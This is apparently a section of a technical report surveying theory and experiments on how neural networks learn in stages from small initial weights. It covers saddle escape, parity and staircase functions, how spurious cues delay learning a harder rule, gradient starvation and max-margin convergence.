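When a unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, small differences in the starting weights can separate the units. This happens in linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention in which each head multiplies two weight matrices together. The growth then resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008. At t = 99 the first has reached 1, while the second is still at 0.038. The first unit started 25% larger and is now 26 times as large, so it does the fitting while the others remain close to zero.

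These two results are proved only for simplified equations that hold near the saddle at zero. Zhang and colleagues claim that the same thing happens at each later saddle, based on simulations and arguments they describe as heuristic. They conjecture that separation between units also occurs when a unit's output is a cubic or higher power of the weights. For deep networks, they conjecture that each layer shows one type of separation or the other, depending on whether its units are linear or quadratic in their own weights.

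Simulations agreed with the predictions about width and data. Adding hidden units to a linear network hardly changed the loss curve, because all the units learn the same direction together. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together. When all the strengths were equal, the linear network went straight from zero to the full solution, while linear self-attention still learned in stages.

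### When the stages disappear

Zhang and colleagues state two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. First, the starting weights must lie close to an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than a perfect fit requires. Second, the path out of each saddle must stay close to an invariant manifold with only a few more effective units than the saddle. If all directions have equal strength, they grow at the same time, which violates the second condition.

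Networks with tanh units are a less obvious exception. Since tanh is almost linear near zero, the hidden units line up at first, as they do in a linear network. But rescaling the input of a tanh unit does not rescale its output by the same factor, so units with proportional weights do not stay proportional. Training is then no longer guided towards a one-unit saddle, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks probably do not learn in stages in general.

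Large random weights violate the condition on the start, because they are almost certainly far from every narrow manifold. In simulations, the plateaus became shorter as the starting scale increased, but at intermediate scales the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. The condition depends on the distance from a narrow network, which can be short even when the weights are large. For example, a linear network that starts with large weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation, goes through plateaus after a rapid initial drop in loss.

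Training also has no intermediate stages when a single unit is enough for a perfect fit. This includes every linear network with one output, however many hidden units it has, because one unit can compute any linear function of the input. The exception is important here because a two-class task usually needs only one output.

This path also depends on the optimiser. Spectral gradient descent, which updates all directions of a weight matrix by equal amounts, does not follow it.

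### The first escape in deep networks

Two sets of proofs go further for deep networks, but only for the first departure from zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with smooth activations, squared loss and a single output. They let the first r layers start at a small scale ε while the remaining layers start at ordinary size. A chain of single weights shows the idea. If the r small weights are equal, each begins by growing as

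dw/dt = Γw^(r−1),

where Γ is the strength of the correlation with the label. For r = 2 and a = w², this is the early part of the logistic equation above. With Γ = 1, growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 2.3 units of time for r = 2, 90 for r = 3 and 4,950 for r = 4.

Rawal and DeWeese proved the same scaling for the full network. As ε shrinks, the escape time stays bounded for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Width and the total number of layers affect only the constant factor. If the other properties of the task stay within fixed bounds, the escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, which is now the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the label times the input.

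The network leaves the saddle along this one vector, so if several features of the input contribute to the label, it starts learning them together, in fixed proportions, instead of one after another. In simulations with several features, the length of the vector predicted escape times with an average error of 0.8%. Adding up the strengths of the features separately, which ignores the angles between them, gave an error of 49%. Learning the features together is consistent with the two-component example, because the network there had several outputs and E[yx] was a matrix with more than one direction. The theorem covers training only until soon after the network leaves the saddle, so stages may still appear later.

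ReLU networks need separate treatment because ReLU has a kink at zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, split the movement of the weights into changes in direction and overall size. Near zero, the direction changes much faster than the size. If the direction settles, it settles on an *escape direction*, along which the weights then grow without turning. The theorem describes the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most order 1/√ℓ of the sum of the weight matrix's squared singular values. The deeper layers are therefore close to rank one, and their ReLUs have little effect.

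The constants in this bound make it informative only for extremely deep networks. They depend on the size of the data times the size of the initial gradient, divided by the escape speed. If this ratio is 2, the bound rules nothing out until the network has about 450 layers, when it falls below 100%. Experiments are better evidence for networks of ordinary depth. When Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits from small weights, one singular value dominated every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second emerged towards the end of training.

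They also found a case where the fastest escape is not the simplest. The data are eight points evenly spaced on a circle with alternating labels, and the network has three layers. The fastest escape direction with rank one in every layer has speed √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, but another direction, with rank two in the first layer, has speed 0.5. In their experiments, gradient descent with the total size of the weights held fixed found the faster direction more often in wider networks.

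Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks generally find the fastest direction. Finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so the necessary width might grow exponentially in the worst case. They also conjecture that later saddles gradually raise the *bottleneck rank*, the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole function can pass.

### When training stops at a simpler solution

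The same difference in how fast weights change direction and size can determine which solution a two-layer ReLU network reaches. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) analysed this *early alignment* in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. While the weights are tiny, each hidden unit turns according to the average of yx over the examples that activate it. It stops turning when it points along or directly against that average, or when the average is zero. Units that started in all directions gather into a few clusters, so the wide network then behaves like a narrow one.

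The number of clusters depends on the amount of data. With n perpendicular inputs, the network has on the order of 2ⁿ possible resting directions, so it can remain effectively wide. Once n exceeds roughly d·log d, where d is the number of input coordinates, every resting direction lies close to one that unlimited data would give. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and the label is a linear function of them, there are only two such directions. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number stays small whenever a small network generated the labels.

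Their main theorem covers the whole of training when the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise. If the number of training examples n is at least of order d³·log d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and the starting scale is at most of order 1/d, the network converges with high probability to the difference of two ReLU units, which is almost exactly the ordinary least-squares fit. This holds for any width, even if the network has enough units to fit every noisy label. The network therefore stops at a higher training loss than it could reach, which makes it predict new examples better. Ignoring constants, the required n is about 2,300 for 10 coordinates and 4.6 million for 100.

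Boursier and Flammarion's proof applies only when the inputs are symmetric and nearly equally spread in all directions, and none lie close to the plane where the true function is zero. Under these conditions, each hidden unit stays active on the same examples after the alignment phase.

The theorem shows that a wide network can stay permanently at a simple solution with no penalty on the weights. This is harmless in the theorem because the simple solution leaves only random noise unexplained. A shortcut would leave unexplained the labels that contradict the cue, which the structured solution could explain. If all of a network's units had aligned with the cue, the network might then stay at the shortcut, making R infinite. The theorem doesn't establish this, because labels that conflict with a cue are not independent noise.

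### Attention heads compete, then divide the work

Transformers go through stages of this kind in a task whose patterns all have the same form. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. The twelve positions form three groups, whose influence on the next token differs by a constant factor. One attention head per group is enough to solve the task.

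They trained transformers with one block and three heads, which started by attending to all positions equally. Early in training, all three heads concentrated on the most influential group. Later one head moved to the second group, and by the end each head attended to a different group. As attention shifted, the full network's predictions first came close to those of a network given only four previous positions, then one given eight, and finally one given all twelve.

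The strength of each group's influence can explain the order here, but the number of units cannot, since each group needs only one head. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally influential, random differences in the starting weights led the network to learn one pattern first, and it then learned the other two at the same time. Learning still happened in stages when they reversed the order of importance, so a preference for nearby positions does not explain the order either.

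Smaller starting weights slowed the process. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only the most influential pattern, as the theorem on invariant manifolds predicts for identical units. With a smaller dataset, the network also completed fewer stages before its validation loss reached its minimum. With 600 samples, the third pattern received almost no attention even after the network had begun to overfit.

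The proofs cover a simplified regression version of the task with unlimited data. They give sufficient conditions for nearly identical heads to converge together on the strongest pattern, then describe how one head can move away while the others compensate. The evidence for the stages in the actual transformers is experimental.

### When "fewer units first" means "shortcut first"

None of these theorems is about shortcuts. If a network learns solutions with fewer units first, it learns the shortcut first only where the shortcut needs fewer units than the rule or has the stronger signal. Which of these conditions holds, if either, depends on the task.

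The shortcut has both advantages in a task like LaBonte and Muthukumar's, where it is a single-coordinate cue, the structured solution is an exclusive-or rule, and every coordinate is ±1. A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms needs only two hidden units for the cue but at least four for the exclusive-or. A ReLU unit that is active on an input is inactive when every coordinate changes sign, but the exclusive-or keeps its value, so the network needs at least two units to push the output up and two to push it down.

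As before, the label is uncorrelated with either rule coordinate and has correlation 1 − 2q with the cue, so the vector E[yx] points along the cue alone. Under the conditions of Rawal and DeWeese, a deep network with smooth units leaves the saddle with an output almost proportional to the cue, so its predictions nearly match the shortcut. Until then the network is nearly linear, so its output changes sign when all the inputs do. A function with this property agrees with the exclusive-or on only half of balanced examples. The network therefore comes close to the shortcut before the rule, which gives S < R, although the theorem gives no value for R.

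The theorem does not fully establish the claim about hitting times, because one of its conditions is that the network's initial output has a small positive correlation with the signal. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so with symmetric random weights the condition fails for at least half of all initialisations. A result that holds with probability close to 1 would have to cover those initialisations too.

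The order reverses when the rule is a single coordinate and the cue is the exclusive-or of two others. By the same reasoning, the network then learns the rule first, even if the cue predicts the correct label on 95% of examples.

When the rule and the cue are each a single coordinate, the signal E[yx] determines which the network learns first. In the earlier example with A = 1, B = 2 and q = 0.05, E[yx] is (1, 1.8). A two-layer linear network with tiny initial weights moves away from zero along this vector, so its output is proportional to y + 3.6z. This output has the sign of the cue z on every example, and at the best scale it removes 88% of the initial squared loss. The cue leads under the same condition as before. Because one unit can represent both the cue and the rule, there is no second saddle at which the network could pick up the rule. The network turns towards the rule gradually,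 as the model with fixed features did.

For photographs, nobody knows how many units a network needs to recognise a background or a bird, but the vector E[yx] can be computed from the training images before training. Checking whether its predictions follow the background would help forecast the first escape of a smooth network with tiny starting weights. This forecast would not apply to the Waterbirds network described earlier, because its pretrained weights start far from zero.

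## Proofs for non-linear networks given a shortcut and a harder rule

The theorems on small starting weights apply to a shortcut only after someone has worked out how many units it needs or how strong its signal is. Two groups, Qiu and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar, instead build the shortcut into data made of bits coded as +1 and −1. The rule is a function of a few bits, and the shortcut is a simpler function of other bits. Both analyses rely on a fact about the size of the first gradients.

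### Why fewer bits give a larger gradient

Flipping any one of the k bits in a parity flips the result, so knowing all but one of them gives no information about the result. Exclusive-or (XOR) is the two-bit case, up to a sign.

Consider a hidden ReLU unit whose weights all have the same magnitude, in a network whose output is still near zero. The gradient on the unit's weight for bit x_j is proportional to the average of y·x_j over the examples that activate the unit. If the label y is a parity of k bits that include x_j, then y·x_j is the product of the other k − 1 bits, because x_j² = 1. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly the unit's on/off state correlates with that product.

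That on/off state is a majority vote among all n bits, with some of them flipped. A majority vote correlates weakly with each bit and far more weakly with products of several bits. With 101 bits, the correlation has magnitude 0.080 for any single bit and 0.0008 for any product of three bits.

In general, a parity of k bits gives a gradient of order n^(−(k−1)/2) on the relevant weights. This gradient is of order one when the label equals a single bit, and each extra bit in the parity shrinks it by a factor of about √n. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) point out in *SGD learning on neural networks* that the gradient on the other weights is only of order n^(−(k+1)/2).

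### When easy terms help with hard ones

Two functions of the same degree can differ in how many examples a network needs to learn them. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares two functions of three unknown bits among d, z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. Both have degree 3, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either. With on the order of d examples, a very wide two-layer network trained by SGD in the feature-learning regime can learn the second function but not the first.

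The difference comes from the gradients. The term z₁ gives a gradient of order one, so the weight on z₁ grows first. Once that weight is large, the unit's on/off state depends mostly on z₁. For the term z₁z₂, the gradient on the second weight is the average of z₁ over the examples on which the unit is active. This average has now risen from order d^(−1/2) at the start to order one. The gradient on the third weight then increases in the same way once the first two weights are large.

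Functions of this kind are called staircases. Abbe and colleagues proved that on the order of d examples can be enough only if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The condition is also sufficient, except for a negligible set of coefficients. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ satisfies it, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because its last term adds two new bits.

The 2023 paper extends this to larger jumps. The *leap complexity* L of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For example, z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 4, z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 2, and the full staircase on four bits has leap 1. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million steps for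 the first function and a hundred for each of the other two.

The proven result is narrower. The theorem covers two-layer networks with smooth activations on Gaussian inputs, and only target functions that are single products or sums of nested products. Training is explicitly regularised: the procedure fits the first layer before the second, projects the first-layer weights to keep them bounded, and puts a ridge penalty on the second layer. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, both layers were trained at once with a constant step size. The target function had nested terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, and the network learned them in that order, with plateaus in between.

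A shortcut differs from the lower steps of a staircase because the rule does not contain the cue's bits. Qiu and colleagues show that, in their data, the average of the label times any product of bits is the same as if the label were the rule plus (1 − 2q) times the cue. With a one-bit cue z₃ and the rule z₁z₂, that sum has leap 2, just like the rule alone, so learning z₃ does not make z₁ or z₂ easier to find. A learned cue does harm by changing the loss and the hidden units, and leap complexity gives no reason to expect this harm.

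### A short parity against a long one

In the theoretical part of Qiu and colleagues' paper, the label is the parity of c bits, the cue is the parity of s other bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The two parities agree on each example with probability 1 − q.

At the start of training, the gradient on a cue bit stands out from that on irrelevant bits by an amount of order (1 − 2q)·n^(−(s−1)/2). For a rule bit, the amount is of order n^(−(c−1)/2). Up to constant factors, the cue therefore has the larger gradient when

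1 − 2q > n^(−(c−s)/2).

For a two-bit cue and a four-bit rule among 101 bits, the right-hand side is about 0.01, so the cue leads if it is right on more than about 50.5% of the training examples. The constants can matter a lot in small problems. For a four-bit cue and a ten-bit rule among 21 bits, the formula gives 0.0001, but the exact correlations of the majority vote give a threshold near 0.05, which still requires the cue to be right only about 52.5% of the time.

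A larger gradient at the start does not guarantee that the network learns the cue. To prove that the network can learn it, Qiu and colleagues train the layers separately. They take one large gradient step on the first layer, set to zero every weight whose gradient is below average, and then train only the output weights. If c is much larger than s and the network has on the order of 2^s·log s units, this procedure learns the cue from a number of examples polynomial in n, with an exponent proportional to s. They also use special starting weights, with every first-layer weight at +1 or −1 and units in pairs that cancel.

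Setting the small weights to zero removes the rule's bits from the network, so this procedure cannot later learn the rule. The theorem therefore shows that the first gradient is enough to identify the cue, but it does not prove S < R for ordinary SGD.

Their next result concerns how much a learned cue slows the rule. Suppose one part of the network already uses the cue as well as possible, with the output ±m for m = log((1 − q)/q) derived earlier, and the rest of the network outputs almost zero. Under cross-entropy, each example on which the cue is right now has a gradient of magnitude q, and each example on which it is wrong has one of magnitude 1 − q. Both magnitudes were ½ before the network learned the cue. The average pull towards the rule is therefore (1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q), where it used to be ½. The ratio is

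4q(1 − q),

which is 0.36 at q = 0.1 and 0.04 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.01, the rest of the network therefore starts learning the rule at one twenty-fifth of the normal rate. The degree of the cue does not appear in this factor. Qiu and colleagues explain the extra harm from simpler cues by timing: the network learns a simpler cue sooner, so the slowdown starts sooner.

The same division into two parts also helps determine whether the cue persists. Qiu and colleagues write the loss in terms of a rule margin and a cue margin, and state that the best cue margin goes to zero as the rule margin grows without limit. Minimising the loss instead gives a limit of ½ log((1 − q)/q). At q = 0.1, the best cue margin falls from 2.2 towards 1.1 as the rule margin grows. This strengthens their conclusion that the cue remains in the network even after the rule determines the predictions.

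### Parity and staircase experiments

The experiments train both layers together, so they test the ordering more directly than the proof does. In the standard setting, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on cross-entropy loss, using SGD with momentum 0.5, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 fresh examples, and no weight decay.

With a cue of degree 4, a rule of degree 10 and q = 0.1, the network first matched the cue, with no sign of the rule, and learned the rule later. This is a clear case of S < R. Simpler cues delayed learning of the rule more, but even a cue almost as complex as the rule delayed it noticeably. Deeper networks behaved similarly.

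The delay changed little as q fell to about 0.2, then rose sharply. Even at q = 0.01, the network eventually fitted the rule perfectly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold arises partly because the cue's gradient exceeds the rule's only when the correlation is strong enough. For degrees 4 and 10, that condition already holds at q = 0.47, so it is unlikely to explain a change near 0.2. The slowdown factor fits better because it is still 0.64 at q = 0.2 and drops quickly as q falls further.

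Fresh data at every step was important. When the researchers trained on 20,000 fixed examples, the final correlation with the rule was low in many parity runs, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

Hidden units that picked up the cue early kept large weights on its bits throughout training. The units that eventually learned the rule were ones that had not picked up the cue at the start. At q = 0.4, the network partly lost its representation of the cue while learning the rule, but it kept the representation when the cue was more reliable.

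Qiu and colleagues saw the overlapping phases mentioned earlier when they used staircases, with degree 7 for the cue, degree 14 for the rule and q = 0.1. Because labels must be +1 or −1, they used the sign of the staircase sum.

The initial correlations may explain why the phases overlapped. Each staircase contains a single-bit term. The formulas give the label a correlation of 0.21 with the first bit of the rule and 0.25 with the first bit of the cue. The rule and the cue therefore start with gradients of similar size, although one has twice the degree of the other. For staircases, the size of the easiest terms predicts the order of learning better than the degree of the whole function does.

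This overlap has a practical cost. Methods such as Just Train Twice train a first network briefly, treat its mistakes as the examples that conflict with the cue, and give those examples more weight in a second run. On the parity data, this kind of method found the conflicting examples. On a harder staircase task, with degrees 10 and 14 and 60,000 training examples, the overlap between the examples it picked and the true conflicting ones stayed below one half at every stopping time. (The measure of overlap is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either.)

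### Learning XOR without a shortcut

Qiu and colleagues left a full analysis of training for future work, partly because little was known about how ordinary SGD learns even a two-bit parity. Glasgow (2024) had just analysed that case in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The inputs are d random bits and the label is −x₁x₂. Both layers of a two-layer ReLU network are trained together on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at each step. Glasgow proved that the network learns XOR from about d examples times a power of log d, whereas a fixed kernel needs on the order of d².

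Training has two phases. In the first phase, the output is so small that each unit develops almost independently. A unit's weights in the useful direction of the x₁–x₂ plane grow exponentially from their tiny random values over about log(d)/η steps. In the second phase, units with a strong signal also acquire larger output weights, which make their input weights grow faster, so these units outgrow the rest. Only a small share of units has to develop a strong signal in the first phase.

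Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, proved a version of the result for Gaussian inputs rather than bits, so many examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. The number of examples is again d times a power of log d. Their bound on the final loss shrinks only as 1/√(log log d), which is still about 0.6 when d is a million, ignoring constants. But they also proved that the network is very likely to be right on any input at a fixed distance from the boundary, and in their simulations it made mistakes only very close to the boundary.

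### A one-bit cue and an XOR rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar add a cue to Glasgow's setting. The label is still y = −x₁x₂, but a third bit, x₃, equals y with probability 1 − q. The other d − 3 bits are random. Inputs with x₃ = y form the majority group, and those with x₃ = −y form the minority group.

The network has p hidden units and no bias terms, and its output is the average of a·ReLU(w·x) over the units. Each w starts at a random point on a sphere of radius θ, and each a starts at +θ or −θ. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, using a fresh batch at each step.

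The theorem applies in the limit as d goes to infinity. It requires θ to be smaller than a certain power of 1/log d and batches to contain well over d·log⁶(d)/θ² examples. It also requires q·log d to tend to zero, so q must be far below 1/log d, which is 0.14 for a thousand inputs and 0.07 for a million.

**Phase Ia** gives every unit's weight on x₃ the same sign as its output weight a, so that the unit supports the cue. About half the units start with the wrong sign. A typical weight on x₃ is only about θ/√d, and the gradient pushes it in the right direction with a strength proportional to θ, so all units have the right sign after about √(log d/d)/η steps. Rawal and DeWeese's theorem relied on the initial output happening to correlate positively with the signal, whereas here training corrects the signs.

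**Phase Ib** lasts about log log(d)/η steps. The output is still small, so the loss is almost linear in it, although the network is not linear in its weights. Each unit's cue weight grows geometrically, at a rate proportional to ½ − q. The weights on the rule also grow geometrically, but the constant term in their updates is about √d times smaller than for the cue weight, which is the difference in first gradients between a one-bit and a two-bit function. This gives the cue a large head start, and by the end of the phase the sign of the output equals x₃ on nearly all inputs.

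**Phase II** takes up most of training, about (log d/log log d + log(1/θ))/η steps. The margins are now nearly equal and opposite, about +γ on the majority and −γ on the minority. Each cue weight w then changes by approximately

ηw·(1 − q − σ(γ))

per step, where σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). The majority pulls the weight up with strength (1 − q)(1 − σ(γ)), and the minority pulls it down with strength qσ(γ).

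The rule falls further behind for two reasons. First, the majority examples have large margins, so their gradients are small. Second, the gradient towards the rule depends on how often x₁ and x₂ determine whether a unit is active, and once the cue weight is large, x₃ nearly always determines it. A cue that shares no bits with the rule slows learning of the rule by controlling when units are active, which is also how a step of a staircase helps with the next term.

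By the theorem, accuracy at the end of Phase II is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a constant C. These bounds tend to 1 and 0 as d grows.

Only Phase II requires q to be so small. The cue weights grow while σ(γ) < 1 − q, so they stop when γ reaches log((1 − q)/q), the best margin for a predictor that uses only the cue. The proof requires them to keep growing until γ is about log log d, because the bound on the rule's weights tightens as γ grows. At that margin, e^(−γ) is about 1/log d, so q must be smaller than about 1/log d.

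Phase I of the proof works for any constant q below one half, and it shows that S is at most of order log log(d)/η. It also shows that the rule's weights stay tiny up to that point, so R is very unlikely to come earlier, although LaBonte and Muthukumar do not state the result in terms of hitting times. The theorem's condition on q is needed to show that the shortcut lasts. The theorem gives no upper bound on R.

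They describe Phase II as lasting as long as XOR alone would take to learn. This is true of the number of examples, up to powers of log d, but the number of steps depends on the starting scale θ. If θ is a power of 1/log d, Phase II is shorter than Glasgow's log(d)/η steps by a factor of about log log d. If θ is a power of 1/d, the numbers of steps match, but the required batches are larger by a power of d.

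### When q stays constant

If q is fixed as d grows, the cue's margin eventually reaches log((1 − q)/q), then stops growing or starts to shrink. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not prove what happens next in the full network. They ran simulations with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units, θ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 5,000 examples.

With small q, the minority margin stayed strongly negative. With large enough q, several units learned the rule around step 500. The network then split into separate groups of units for the cue and the rule, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. In similar runs with 50 units, networks trained with the larger values of q eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly.

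To estimate the delay, they also analysed an idealised model with one unit. Let v be its cue weight and r its rule weight, let its output weight equal v, and let τ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The model is

dv/dτ = v·[(1 − q)σ(−v(v + r)) − qσ(v(v − r))]

dr/dτ = v²r·[(1 − q)σ(−v(v + r)) + qσ(v(v − r))].

While r is negligible, v² settles at m = log((1 − q)/q). The second bracket is then 2q(1 − q), so r grows exponentially at rate 2q(1 − q)m. If r starts at r₀, it catches up with v at

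τ* = log(√m/r₀) / (2q(1 − q)m).

The following values use r₀ = 0.001, a typical starting size for θ = 0.01 and 100 inputs.

| q | m | Growth rate of r | Crossing time τ* | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 33 | 660 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.444 | 15.9 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 18.5 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

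Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the crossing time by about 4.6, whereas the slowdown factor of Qiu and colleagues alone would give about 9. The increase is smaller mainly because a more reliable cue has a larger equilibrium weight. In this model, that also means a larger output weight, which speeds up learning of the rule.

These times are measured from when the cue reaches its equilibrium. If the cue weight starts at 0.01 and q = 0.1, reaching equilibrium adds about 12 to τ, for a total of roughly 620 steps, the same order of magnitude as the 500 steps in the simulations. Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay only logarithmically. With r₀ = 0.000001, the crossing time is 36 for q = 0.1 and 160 for q = 0.01.

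The formula is proved for the simplified equations under one further approximation, which ignores r's effect on the margins. That effect matters only near the crossing. The simplified equations have not been proved to describe the network. LaBonte and Muthukumar obtained the equation for r by treating an upper bound on r's growth as an equality and replacing one of the factors. They also put the cue and the rule in the same unit, although different units learned them in their simulations.

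Another problem is that the crossing time in the table is shortest near q = 0.2, rises again for less reliable cues, and becomes infinite as q approaches one half. But at q = one half the cue carries no information, and Glasgow's theorem shows that the network learns XOR without trouble. The error arises because the formula ties the output weight to the cue weight, so the rule cannot grow when the cue is weak. The formula is therefore plausible only for fairly reliable cues. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that a full proof for constant q could take the limit of infinite width and follow the distribution of weights across all the units.

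## Whether training leaves the shortcut when nothing penalises it

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model, the network shifts from the cue to the rule because it keeps receiving new examples that contradict the cue. A network with a fixed training set can instead memorise the conflicting examples in it, which leaves small gradients under cross-entropy. How much the network can still change after that depends on the loss, the number of conflicting examples and how easily it can memorise them.

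### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In the paper's setting, every example of a class contains the common feature, but only some also contain the rare one. Once the common feature makes the network confident, even the examples with the rare feature produce small gradients, so the network learns that feature slowly.

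Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, illustrate this with points in a plane and a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units. When a narrow gap along the horizontal axis separated the two classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser each failed to change this. When they shifted the points slightly to close the gap, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In this report's terms, the shift changed q from zero to a small positive number.

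Their theorem shows that, for two overlapping features in the kernel regime, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. But it compares the optima of a cross-entropy loss with a ridge penalty, so it does not directly establish when the network learns each feature or what happens without a penalty.

In the two-coordinate example from the kernel section, if the cue is perfect and both weights start at zero, every gradient points along (A, B), so the contributions of the rule and the cue stay in the ratio A² to B² throughout training. Under cross-entropy, the margins grow as ln t and each example's gradient falls roughly as 1/t. The rule's contribution keeps growing but never catches up with the cue's.

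Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises the square of the network's output. They tested it on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit predicts the label 75% of the time and the colour predicts it 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% at test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Both networks scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network was less confident in its predictions from colour, which let the digit outweigh the colour. This is weak evidence about whether training leaves a shortcut, because the colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, and the researchers tuned the settings on the test data.

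### The max-margin direction and its speed

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where unpenalised training ends up when a linear classifier can fit every label. With the logistic loss and a small enough learning rate, the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights grow without limit, but predictions depend only on their direction, which approaches that of ŵ, the *max-margin* solution. This happens because the gradient of an example shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually determine every update.

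The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/ln t. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw similarly slow progress in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

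Soudry and colleagues report that losses with polynomial tails, which fall more slowly at large margins than the exponential loss, do not lead to the max-margin solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies which tails do lead to it, and how variable step sizes can speed up convergence for the exponential loss.

In the two-coordinate example, the max-margin solution ignores the cue whenever q is above zero. If u is the rule's contribution and v is the cue's, the margins are u + v where the cue is right and u − v where it is wrong. The smallest-norm weights that make both margins at least 1 have u = 1 and v = 0. Training has this same limit for any q above zero, but the value of q affects how fast training approaches it.

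### Statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why linear classifiers use a cue even when the structured feature alone separates the classes. One reason they found is *statistical skew*, in which examples that agree with the cue outnumber those that conflict with it.

They solved the simplest case exactly. Let A = B = 1, start both weights at zero and use the exponential loss e^(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. Gradient flow then gives

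d(u + v)/dt = 2(1 − q)e^(−(u + v))

d(u − v)/dt = 2q·e^(−(u − v)),

so the two margins evolve separately:

u + v = ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t)

u − v = ln(1 + 2qt).

The cue's contribution, v, is half their difference. It rises from zero towards ½ ln((1 − q)/q) and never decreases. The cue loses influence only because u keeps growing, which makes v/u fall as 1/ln t. The values for q = 0.05 are as follows.

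| t | Rule's contribution u | Cue's contribution v | Ratio v/u | Margin where cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 11.51 |
| 10¹² | 26.80 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 25.33 |

The last column is positive throughout, so this classifier follows the rule on every example from the start. The remaining weight on the cue causes errors only if the cue is stronger at test time than in training. To change a prediction, a reversed cue would need to be 2.7 times as strong as in training at t = 100, and 8.8 times as strong at t = 1,000,000. The logarithmic rate therefore describes how quickly the classifier becomes robust to stronger cues, and the hitting time R can be far shorter than that rate suggests.

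A cue that is strong in training does delay R. With A = 1, B = 2, q = 0.05 and the logistic loss, solving the equations numerically shows that the model follows the cue until t ≈ 22, or about 2,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. With squared loss the same crossing came at t ≈ 2.9. For a very strong cue and small q, the logistic crossing time is approximately

(1 + ½ ln(1/q)) / (2q),

which is about 25 for q = 0.05 and 365 for q = 0.005. The delay grows slightly faster than 1/q, but it is nothing like the astronomical times in the table.

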